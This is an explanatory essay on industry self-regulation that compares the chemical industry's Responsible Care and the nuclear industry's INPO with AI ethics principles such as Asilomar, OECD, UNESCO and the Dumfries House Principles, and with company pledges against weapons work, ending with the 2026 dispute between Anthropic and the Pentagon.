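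The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting environmental goals and tracking its progress, but they did not require any particular level of emissions. A company with modest goals could therefore pass, much as it could have satisfied the old codes.

However, audits of management systems sometimes seem to help. The association modelled its certification on ISO 14001, the international environmental standard. Vidovic and colleagues note that the two most systematic studies of that standard found larger pollution cuts at certified plants than at others. Other studies of ISO 14001 found little or no benefit.

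### How INPO inspects nuclear plants

The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, in addition to following strict government rules. Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its board consists mainly of utility chief executives, so it is no more independent of its industry than the chemical association was, but it inspects its members far more thoroughly.

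According to the oil spill commission, in about 2010 INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years, with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent INPO inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying data from the site, two weeks at the plant and up to two more writing its report.

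Inspectors watched people work at the plant and saw how operators handled simulator exercises. INPO discouraged inspectors from relying on checklists, because a plant can satisfy every item and still be badly run. Managers had to reply with a plan for fixing each problem the inspectors found. INPO followed up at the weaker plants and arranged for other utilities to help them.

This work required expert staff. The utilities funded INPO, which had a budget of $99 million in 2010 and matched industry salaries. Government regulators often lose their best people to the companies they oversee, but INPO largely avoided that problem.

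INPO graded each site from 1 (the best) to 5. At an annual conference, INPO's president met privately with the 26 utility chief executives and told them every site's grade. About 40% of sites earned a 1, and 10% to 15% received a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain why on the spot. At dinner afterwards, INPO named and congratulated only the plants with the top grade.

A poor grade also cost a utility money, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the mutual company through which the utilities insure their plants, looked at INPO's grades and charged safer plants lower premiums. The insurer also required each utility to belong to INPO or show that it had equivalent oversight. No utility had ever left INPO, and one that did would probably have lost its insurance.

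INPO had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects nuclear plants and can shut them down. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO kept its reports confidential, but it met the NRC four times a year and told the agency about serious problems at particular plants.

### Peach Bottom

INPO's best-known test came at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. In January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent the company's board a letter listing INPO's warnings in order. Philadelphia Electric's president forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

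INPO found clear signs of declining performance at the plant in December 1984 and told the company's two top executives. It returned earlier than usual, in December 1985, and gave the plant a 5. Pate met the two executives privately in April 1986, and INPO sent a team to check on progress. By October 1986 conditions had improved slightly, and the plant's grade improved from 5 to 4. The NRC was also unhappy with the plant, and its chairman had met the chief executive to say so.

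On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on duty. The reports came from General Electric engineers whom the utility had hired to make the control room more professional. They had first complained to the utility's managers, without success. According to the utility's own interviews, operators had played video games and held rubber-band fights in the control room, and on one occasion everyone in it was asleep.

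INPO became much more forceful after the shutdown. At the company's request, it formed a panel of industry experts to advise on the recovery. The panel objected that management was blaming the operators when the fault lay with company headquarters. In September 1987 INPO again gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote that the situation was "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and that no one in the corporate organisation appeared to have been held accountable. He asked the company to send copies of his letter to its insurer, the plant's other owners and the NRC.

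Austin resigned on 3 February 1988, five days after he forwarded the letter, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group. Other senior executives also lost their jobs, and the oil spill commission reports that the case convinced the industry of INPO's power.

Peach Bottom is weaker evidence for self-regulation than this reputation suggests. The oil spill commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the shutdown, but Pate, in his chronology, attributes it to the reports of sleeping operators. The commission also states that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, yet Peach Bottom ran for more than a year after receiving one. INPO had diagnosed the problem correctly but could not make the company fix it. It got the managers removed only after the regulator had closed the plant and the company needed permission to reopen.

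### Whether INPO made nuclear power safer

American nuclear plants have become safer since INPO's early years. The oil spill commission cites far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall in radiation accident rates compared with the 1980s. It concludes that INPO appears to have helped.

These figures compare the industry only with its own past, because every nuclear utility joined INPO. The NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained decades of experience. Utilities also had a commercial reason to improve, because a reactor that shuts down unexpectedly earns nothing.

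Researchers could learn more by checking whether plants with poor grades later improved faster than similar plants with slightly better grades. They would need the grades, which INPO keeps secret. Confidentiality probably makes managers more willing to admit mistakes to inspectors, but the public then has to take much of INPO's success on trust.

INPO probably contributed something, given the details of Peach Bottom and the strength of the incentives, but how much it contributed separately from the NRC is unknown.

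### Evidence from other voluntary programmes

Most voluntary environmental programmes have had small effects or none that researchers could detect. *Reality Check*, a 2007 collection edited by Richard Morgenstern and William Pizer, found mostly modest gains, of about 5%, in case studies from the United States, Europe and Japan.

Studies of the same programme can reach different results depending on their method. The EPA's 33/50 programme asked companies to halve their releases of certain toxic chemicals by 1995. An early study found that participants cut emissions more than other firms did, while later studies found little evidence of an effect. Vidovic and colleagues also list Sustainable Slopes, a programme for ski resorts, among the programmes whose members did no better than non-members. Like Responsible Care in its early years, both programmes relied on participants to monitor themselves.

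Voluntary rules have sometimes done harm by taking the place of law. The oil spill commission gives the example of coal ash, the toxic waste from power stations. The EPA held off regulating it after electric utilities offered a voluntary plan, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash and water. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary scheme from 2004. The agency's chairman ended the scheme during the 2008 financial crisis and called it "fundamentally flawed".

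### Why the two programmes differed

Andrew King, who co-wrote the Responsible Care study, says in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes tend to have impartial checks on compliance and can draw on outside pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. INPO had both, and its members also had stronger financial ties to each other.

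| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO in about 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | About 180 companies | 26 utilities |
| Inspection | Companies assessed themselves | A team of about 20 every two years |
| Cost of a poor result | Gentle pressure from the association | Higher insurance premiums and questions from other chief executives |
| Cost of another member's accident | Damage to the industry's reputation | Damage to reputation, plus losses for the shared insurer |
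| Government's role | Separate pollution laws | A regulator that INPO alerted to serious problems |

Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. The later history of Responsible Care suggests that outside checks are not enough if the rules demand little. The Peach Bottom case suggests that even expert inspection may fail to change a stubborn company until someone can stop its operations. King and Lenox propose that industries may need sanctions imposed by "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and do not compete with it.

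Competition probably mattered too. King and Lenox note that government regulation had reduced economic competition between nuclear utilities. A utility could therefore lend its best engineers to another utility's struggling plant without losing customers. Chemical companies had more reason to keep what they knew to themselves.

INPO has proved hard to copy in the oil industry. The commission that investigated the 2010 oil spill saw promise in a similar body for offshore drilling. The industry's existing standards came from the American Petroleum Institute, which was also its main lobbyist, and one industry representative told the commission that these standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator". Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* says the nuclear model fits oil poorly for reasons including the industry's fragmentation, antitrust law and the need to protect proprietary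 information. In 2016, the National Academies' *Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* was still urging the industry to create an independent safety organisation that did no lobbying.

Like nuclear utilities, frontier AI developers are few, and a serious accident at one could bring regulation on all of them. But they compete directly for customers and guard their technical secrets, which would hinder the AI standards body that some have proposed. They are also harder to study than chemical companies. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law required every large factory to report its emissions, whether or not it had joined, and they warn that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries.

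## General AI ethics principles, from Asilomar to Dumfries House

The first shared frameworks in AI were much less detailed than Responsible Care, which gave chemical companies more than 100 management practices to adopt. Most were short lists of values, such as fairness and transparency, and few named anyone to check whether developers upheld them. Researchers, companies and governments have been writing such lists since 2016, and a prominent new one appeared on 4 December 2026.

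Supporters of these lists hoped to give the field a common vocabulary, influence professional habits and lay the groundwork for legislation. Few expected them to change products immediately. The vocabulary spread, and legislators wrote some of it into law, but evidence that general principles changed what developers built is much harder to find.

### Asilomar and the Partnership on AI

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, brought more than 100 AI researchers and other experts to Asilomar, where biologists had agreed containment rules in 1975. The organisers drew up a list of candidate principles from earlier reports, and participants argued over the wording in small groups. The organisers kept only the 23 principles that at least 90% of participants supported, and these became the Asilomar AI Principles.

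Some of the principles concern research funding and culture, others concern ethics, and the last five deal with longer-term risks. Under one, teams should cooperate to avoid "corner-cutting on safety standards". Under another, developers of highly autonomous systems should ensure that the systems' goals and behaviour align with human values for as long as they operate. This was a demanding standard because nobody knew how to meet it.

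More than 5,000 people eventually signed the Asilomar principles, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI. They signed as individuals, so their employers took on no commitment. California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018 with a resolution that created no legal duties. The Future of Life Institute, which published the principles, set up no system for inspecting anyone's work.

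The 90% rule helped build consensus, but it also favoured broad wording, since a small minority could block anything more exact. The AI researchers also had no scale of danger like the one the biologists of 1975 had used to match particular experiments to particular precautions. As a result, it is hard to say what would count as a breach of the principles. Elon Musk signed them and in 2023 founded xAI, which joined the race to build the most capable models. That does not violate the principle on cooperation, because any competitor can say its own safety work is good enough.

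Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft had already announced the Partnership on AI in September 2016, and Apple joined a few months later. The partnership also admitted universities and campaign groups, and divided its board equally between companies and non-profit organisations. Members endorsed eight general tenets, including a promise to work to maximise the benefits of AI, but did not have to submit to audits.

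The Partnership's most useful work has been research and guidance. In 2019 it published a report criticizing the software that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend, and in 2020 it launched a public database of AI incidents. Outsiders could use these, but neither required member companies to do anything.

Two departures in 2020 showed the limits of this arrangement. Baidu, the first Chinese member, did not renew its membership, reportedly because of the cost. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned that October, saying it had not seen the Partnership change member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now had its own agenda, including a ban on some uses of facial recognition, which other members did not support, but it had been a member for more than a year and had no obvious reason to understate the Partnership's influence.

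### Agreements between governments

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI principles in May 2019. All 36 members and six other countries agreed to them. The G20 group of large economies, which includes China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from the same text a month later.

The OECD text contains five principles for those who develop or use AI and five recommendations for governments. The principles cover inclusive growth and well-being, human rights and fairness, transparency, safety, and accountability. A 2024 revision added more on misinformation and the environment. It also added that there should be ways to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm.

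An OECD recommendation is a political commitment without legal force, and follow-up consists mainly of reporting. The OECD has run a public database of national AI policies since 2020 and publishes reviews of what governments have done. These are useful for counting strategies and laws, but they provide little information about conduct inside companies. Governments agreed on how developers should behave, but the companies were not parties to the agreement.

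UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, achieved the widest agreement. All 193 of its member states adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021, although the United States was not a member at the time. The recommendation is longer than the OECD's text and in places much firmer. It states that AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance and that, as a rule, people should not hand life-and-death decisions to AI systems.

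UNESCO asks governments to report on their progress and has helped dozens assess how ready their laws and institutions are for AI. It cannot penalise a government that ignores the recommendation. China adopted the text and continued to operate one of the world's largest surveillance systems. In 2024 eight companies, including Microsoft and Lenovo, signed an agreement with UNESCO to apply the recommendation in their own work, but most of the leading frontier developers did not sign.

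### Agreement on words

By 2019 researchers had enough sets of principles to compare. In *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) analysed 84 documents from companies, governments, professional bodies and other organisations, and sorted their contents into 11 broad principles. No principle appeared in all 84 documents, but five appeared in more than half.

| Principle | Documents, out of 84 | What the documents disagreed about |
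|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Whether to explain decisions, disclose data or publish code |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Whether to prevent bias or share AI's benefits more widely |
| Avoiding harm | 60 | Which harms matter, from accidents to cyberwarfare |
| Responsibility | 60 | Whether developers, companies or others should answer for harm |
| Privacy | 47 | Whether to rely on technical design, more research or regulation |

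Two organisations could therefore both endorse transparency and ask for different things. For example, a bank could explain to a customer why its software refused a loan without publishing any code, or publish all its code without helping the customer understand the refusal. Jobin and colleagues also found few documents from Africa, South America or Central Asia, so even the agreement on words was partly agreement among richer countries.

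This survey predates the UNESCO recommendation and the current generation of AI models, but the disagreements it found remain because later agreements use many of the same terms.

### Do principles change decisions?

In *Does ACM's code of ethics change ethical decision making in software development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the effect of principles on individuals, recruiting 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computing, had just updated its code for the first time since 1992.

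Participants responded to 11 vignettes describing dilemmas at work, on topics such as collecting users' data, being honest with a customer, using other people's intellectual property and reporting a problem. The researchers showed some participants the code, told them to consider it, and compared their answers with those of a control group. The answers did not differ significantly on any vignette, among either the students or the professionals.

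The control group makes this stronger evidence than most studies of principles provide. However, the sample was small. If the researchers divided the professionals about equally, they had a good chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation or more, but could have missed a smaller one. The study also tested only the effect of reading a code once, with nothing at stake. It did not test what would happen if employers trained people in the code for years or dismissed those who broke it. Participants may already have shared the code's values and so learned little from it.

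Evidence about companies is less direct. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their data, their models and the effects of their products. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the 2025 edition, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

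Part of that fall probably reflects changes in the questions and in the companies included. The index also does not test any particular set of principles, and disclosure might have been even worse without them. Still, transparency was the most widely endorsed principle in the 2019 survey, and six years later developers differed greatly in how transparent they were. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that agreement on the word had produced a common practice.

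### A rule that researchers had to follow

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, took a more concrete step in 2020 by requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering ethical aspects and possible consequences for society. Authors could write that the requirement did not apply to their work. Because a NeurIPS paper can establish a young researcher's career, the organisers had much more power over authors than the ACM's code had over participants in an experiment.

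Authors did write them, but the quality of the statements varied. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read a sample of 300 for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* and found that authors differed widely in how specific they were and how they handled uncertainty. Some described a particular group that might suffer from biased results, while others offered little beyond a general hope that better algorithms would benefit society.

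The conference dropped the separate compulsory statement in 2021 in favour of a checklist. One question was whether authors had discussed possible negative effects on society, and they could answer no. The organisers later made the checklist compulsory and added a code of ethics. In *AI Ethics Statements* (2022), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues conclude from the 2020 experiment that such rules need clearer guidance and better incentives for researchers to take the task seriously.

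The NeurIPS rule changed what researchers wrote, but it is less likely to have changed what they studied, at least in its first year, because most authors wrote the required statement after finishing the work. A requirement at the start of a project, when researchers could still choose a different method, might have had more effect. An institution other than a conference would have had to impose it, since conferences receive only finished papers.

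### Why medicine is different

Many AI principles resemble those of medical ethics, which ask doctors to respect patients' choices, do good, avoid harm and act justly. Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argues in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) that the resemblance is misleading because medicine has four supports for its principles that AI development lacks.

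Doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health, and they have a duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers work for companies that also have to satisfy investors and customers, and the people their systems affect may be neither. Over medicine's long history as a profession, doctors have built up detailed norms about what a good doctor does, whereas AI developers come from many disciplines and have no single profession to set standards for them.

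Third, Mittelstadt argues that medicine has tested ways of turning principles into decisions. Hospitals have ethics committees, and doctors can consult precedents and detailed guidance on consent. An engineer trying to make a system fair, by contrast, must choose between technical definitions of fairness that may conflict. Finally, a doctor who behaves badly can be sued or lose their licence, whereas no licensing body can stop a software engineer from practising.

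This argument fits the earlier cases well. Nuclear operators had inspectors, an insurer and a regulator to back their shared standards. It may also explain why the ACM code had no visible effect, since participants received a list of duties without any institutions to back it.

But medicine did not always have these supports. In the United States, public outrage over the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated, led Congress to pass a law on research ethics in 1974. That law also created the commission that wrote the Belmont Report, the best-known American statement of principles for research on people. Principles and enforcement developed together, and the same might happen in AI. Mittelstadt's comparison is therefore more useful for identifying what AI ethics lacks than for judging what it could achieve. He himself proposes licensing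 developers of high-risk systems and making organisations as well as individuals accountable.

### How one definition reached the law

Defenders of general principles reply that these principles can influence developers indirectly, by shaping later laws. The OECD's definition of an AI system is a good test of this claim because its wording is distinctive enough to trace into legislation.

The OECD's 2019 definition of an AI system described a machine-based system that could make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Congress used almost the same words in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. In November 2023, the OECD revised the definition to cover systems that pursue "explicit or implicit objectives" and infer from their inputs how to produce outputs, including content. The revised definition suited models that learn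 their behaviour from data and generate text or images.

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act defined AI partly through a list of programming techniques. Legislators dropped the list, and the final Act of 2024 closely follows the revised OECD definition. Colorado's 2024 AI law and the Council of Europe's AI convention use similar language. The influence went both ways, since the OECD completed its revision while European negotiators were looking for a definition they could share with other countries.

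The principles also spread to national policy. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix* records that Brazil's national AI strategy lists inclusive growth, human-centred values, transparency and explainability, robustness, and accountability, which are essentially the OECD's headings. A 2023 Brazilian bill added "full reparation for damage" to accountability, which could give victims a much stronger basis for seeking compensation than the general principle.

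The reply is partly right, because the OECD gave legislators wording they might otherwise have spent years negotiating. But a definition determines which systems a law covers, not what their developers must do. Countries can share a definition and still impose very different duties, or none. Crediting the principles with the duties in the European Act would also require separating their influence from that of existing product safety law, on which much of the Act depends.

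### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest set of principles grew out of a meeting on 17 September 2026, when King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House, an estate in Scotland. The guests included Hassabis and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia. According to Constantin (2026), in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions on international affairs, then developed a text in confidential talks with participants. The foundation published the Dumfries House Principles on 4 December, and the King marked the publication with a reception at Buckingham Palace.

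Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists the ten headings. The first calls AI "an essential engine of human progress", and the second describes prudence at the frontier as common sense. The others ask that:

- AI serve people and the environment
- those with power over AI be accountable
- humans remain accountable for the gravest decisions
- developers hold robots and other physical machines to the same standards as software
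- AI be "safe, honest, and transparent by design"
- people share its benefits and burdens fairly
- AI expand opportunities for fulfilling work
- AI widen the benefits of education.

The text beneath the headings is more specific. *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) describes a five-page document that requires a human to make any decision to kill or convict someone, or to deny them care or freedom. The document also opposes unchecked power for any person, company or country, and supports protecting the entry-level jobs in which young people start their careers. Thesis9, citing Politico, adds that people should be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most consequential decisions about health, justice, education and security.

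Reports conflict on whether any company signed the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories, citing the BBC. Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) instead describes participants from those companies and Amazon as contributors to the text. Faisal reports that the document has no list of signatories. KBY Technologies' *Dumfries House Principles* relays a report by the newsletter AI Weekly that no firm formally signed and that royal sources described the companies' involvement as "voluntary support".

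Ditchley organised the talks and had good reason to announce any signatures, but it announced none, so the companies probably took part without signing. If so, the principles have not reached even the first stage of adoption. OpenAI has publicly welcomed them through George Osborne, who runs its work with national governments, but that is easier to abandon than a signed commitment.

The confidential drafting also makes it hard to judge how much the companies conceded. LaCasse quotes the King as acknowledging "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement". Outsiders cannot tell whether anyone proposed firmer promises, such as independent testing before release, and if so, which companies objected.

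No body monitors compliance, and there is no penalty for falling short. Ditchley presents this as deliberate, saying the principles offer values and limits for judging choices and do not prescribe a regulatory system. Hassabis also saw this as a strength, praising the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to questions about values and international cooperation (*King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI*, The Straits Times, 2026).

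Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the principles but was less satisfied with the approach. According to Thesis9, he told the BBC that recent cyber-attacks showed companies could not keep acting as though they alone decided what happened. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, put more of the responsibility on his own profession. In Ditchley's announcement, he called for clarity about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, from design to decommissioning, and for the ability to intervene when something goes wrong.

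### Applying the principles to a release

An invented example shows how much the principles leave open. A company has trained a model that is very good at writing software. In the company's own tests, with all safeguards switched on, the model breaks into a simulated hospital network in six of 50 attempts. A rival is about to release a similar model. The company could release its model now, wait eight weeks for outside experts to test it, or give it first to security teams so they can fix weaknesses in their systems.

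The principle of prudence at the frontier seems to favour waiting, but it does not specify whether a 12% success rate is too high, how long to wait or who should decide. Executives who want an immediate release could argue that the rival's model will create the same danger anyway, and that hospitals need the new model to defend themselves. They could even cite the principle that AI is an engine of progress.

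The requirement that AI be "safe, honest, and transparent by design" is clearer about what the company may tell people. Advertising the model as having passed its safety tests would be dishonest. Transparency is a reason to publish the result, but publishing the successful attacks in detail would help criminals, and the principle doesn't indicate whether transparency or safety should come first. Together, the two principles rule out lying and perhaps releasing a model without any testing, but they don't settle whether to release this one.

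A specific pledge could settle it. Suppose the company had promised not to release a model that broke into the test network in more than 1% of attempts. Anyone with the test records could see that the release would break that promise. There might be good reasons to prefer a different threshold, and a company could design an easy test, but outsiders could at least check whether the company had kept its promise.

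The text on human decisions is more precise than most of the document. A hospital product that automatically refused treatment to some patients would breach the rule in Faisal's account that a human must make such decisions. The right to appeal to a human is a weaker safeguard, because a patient may not know about it or may be too ill to use it. To comply, a company would need to provide both a human decision and a right to appeal.

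Thesis9 suggests that the principles may still be useful to campaigners, journalists and regulators, who could quote them when a company's conduct falls short. This depends on the company caring about the embarrassment and on the gap being obvious. A company whose system sentenced people to prison without a judge would be easy to embarrass, but the developer in the example above could defend any of its three options. KBY Technologies proposes looking for changes in companies' own policies that cite the principles, as a sign of the second stage of adoption.

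### From principles to institutions

The British government wants a broader agreement. Four days before the principles appeared, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports that Burnham hopes world leaders will ratify a global agreement at a summit in Manchester that November.

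In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the Prime Minister's Office says the proposed Manchester Compact should cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Disclosure and independent checks would go beyond the Dumfries House Principles if governments agreed on who must disclose what and who does the checking, which the proposal does not yet specify.

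The G20 endorsed AI principles in 2019, but agreement was easier then because the text demanded little. The United States and China would both have to accept any stronger version, and each has companies it does not want to slow down. Timing is another difficulty. Thesis9, again citing Politico, reports that Burnham himself thinks waiting for the November 2027 summit is too slow.

Pope Leo XIV has made the most direct case for moving on from principles. On 30 October 2026, he told a group of AI scientists that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known, according to Catholic World News in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. He thought that institutions to put them into practice were missing, especially international ones.

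## Company pledges not to build weapons

A few company principles have been precise enough for outsiders to check. In 2018 Google promised not to build AI for weapons, and a large group of researchers and companies pledged not to be involved with weapons that kill people without a human decision. Both promises later conflicted with what a powerful customer, the US Department of Defense, wanted.

### Project Maven and Google's principles

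Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, partly to help the military find targets. Google supplied some of the technology. In April 2018 thousands of its employees signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and dozens resigned the next month, according to Kelleher's *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Google then announced that it would not renew the contract. Days later, on 7 June, it published its AI principles.

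Google listed four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy: weapons and other technology whose main purpose or use is to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, technology that conflicts with international law and human rights, and technology likely to cause overall harm. It allowed exceptions to the last if the benefits were large enough. Google also said it would keep working with the armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

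The principles seem to have influenced at least one later decision. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit the principles. It also lacked some government certifications the contract required, so it might not have won anyway. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors.

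### The pledge on autonomous weapons

On 18 July 2018 the Future of Life Institute, which had also organised the Asilomar AI Principles, announced a narrower promise, the *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018). Signatories promised not to develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons, and not to support others in doing so. More than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed by the launch (Conn, 2018, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*). Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, signed as an organisation, and its head, Demis Hassabis, signed personally. Australian Defence Magazine's *Global tech leaders in pledge against autonomous weapons* also lists Jeff Dean, then head of AI research at Google, as a signatory.

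Conn defines lethal autonomous weapons as those that can identify, target and kill a person without a human making the final decision. The pledge therefore does not cover drones under human control, or systems that only defend against other weapons. Software that picked targets for an officer to approve could breach Google's principles without breaching the pledge. The pledge includes no inspections or penalties.

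### How the policies changed in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until 10 January 2024, when it deleted that phrase. It kept a ban on using its models to harm people or develop weapons. OpenAI said the old wording might have blocked useful work, such as a project with the Pentagon's research agency to make open-source software more secure. Critics replied that a clear ban had become a matter of judgement. That December, OpenAI agreed to help the arms company Anduril improve its defences against drones.

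Meta's terms for Llama, a family of models that anyone can download, banned military use, but on 4 November 2024 the company made an exception for US agencies and contractors working on national security. Meta argued that this would support American security and help American models become the world's standard. Days before the change, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted an older version of Llama. The ban had not stopped them, though it had kept out American contractors who respected the terms.

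Google removed its exclusions of weapons and surveillance on 4 February 2025. In *Responsible AI*, the company explained that AI had become a general-purpose technology, almost as widespread as mobile phones, and that countries were competing to lead in it. It wanted democracies to lead, and companies to help them build AI that "supports national security". It said it would now weigh each project's benefits against its risks and stay consistent with international law and human rights. Its chief legal officer, Kent Walker, told staff that "a lot has changed since 2018", according to HR Grapevine (2025).

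Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, warned in The Boston Globe's *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* that the change might affect what work the company took on. Amnesty International argued in *Google's Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025) that Google could now sell products for use in mass surveillance and in software that speeds up decisions to kill. It wanted governments to pass binding rules because it did not trust companies to regulate themselves.

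### Can a company be right to drop a ban?

A company may have respectable reasons for abandoning a broad ban on weapons work, though outsiders can find it hard to tell a change of mind from a broken promise. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 persuaded many people that democracies need modern arms. A company that refuses all weapons work also refuses to help a country defend itself. If careful companies stay away, the military may buy worse systems from careless ones. Elected governments arguably have a better claim than technology executives to decide how a country fights. Google had also left itself room to change, since a later copy of its *AI Principles* included a warning that the list of exclusions "may evolve".

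These arguments would justify narrowing Google's weapons exclusion. Google instead replaced it with a general weighing of benefits and risks, and named no weapon it would still refuse to build. The case for arming democracies also does little to explain why Google dropped its promise on surveillance.

Google's post didn't mention the promises it was dropping, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) points out. This weakened the company's case for the change. The NIH, by contrast, had relaxed its recombinant DNA rules in public. Google may have sincerely changed its view, but it also had a commercial motive. According to *Google revises AI principles, lifting ban on weapons and surveillance applications*, the old ban had set Google apart from Amazon and Microsoft, which were free to take the work it refused.

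### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic, which develops Claude, also loosened its terms for national security work but still barred the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In July 2025 it signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the main dates of the dispute from a court opinion. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to accept that language. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three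 days later the department ordered its removal from military systems within 180 days.

A promise to obey the law would not have given Anthropic what it wanted. Legal experts cited in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) said that American agencies can lawfully buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which could amount to mass surveillance. The Pentagon did not want a supplier deciding which lawful operations it could carry out, and feared that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform tasks the department considered authorised.

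Anthropic lost the contract and risked losing much more. Turner (2026) recalls in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that Hegseth at first said military contractors must stop using Claude, even for unrelated work. That would have affected some of Anthropic's largest business customers, but Hegseth later backed down. Few AI companies have had a promise tested so clearly. Anthropic may have hoped that its stand would impress staff and other customers, but it kept its limits after the government had told it what it would lose by refusing.

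### How rivals responded

OpenAI announced its own agreement on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. It had publicly supported Anthropic's limits and said its contract protected them too, but some analysts found wide loopholes in the contract. Nolan describes protests by OpenAI staff, a customer boycott and at least one senior resignation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it. xAI also agreed to the Pentagon's terms. Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia later made similar deals.

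Google confirmed on 28 April that it would supply its Gemini models for classified work. A day earlier, more than 580 employees had signed a letter urging Pichai to refuse, according to The Next Web. The contract includes a statement that the Pentagon should not use Gemini for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without proper human supervision. Experts told Nolan that this statement is not binding. Google cannot veto lawful uses and must adjust its safety settings when the government asks. OpenAI, by contrast, says it retains "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

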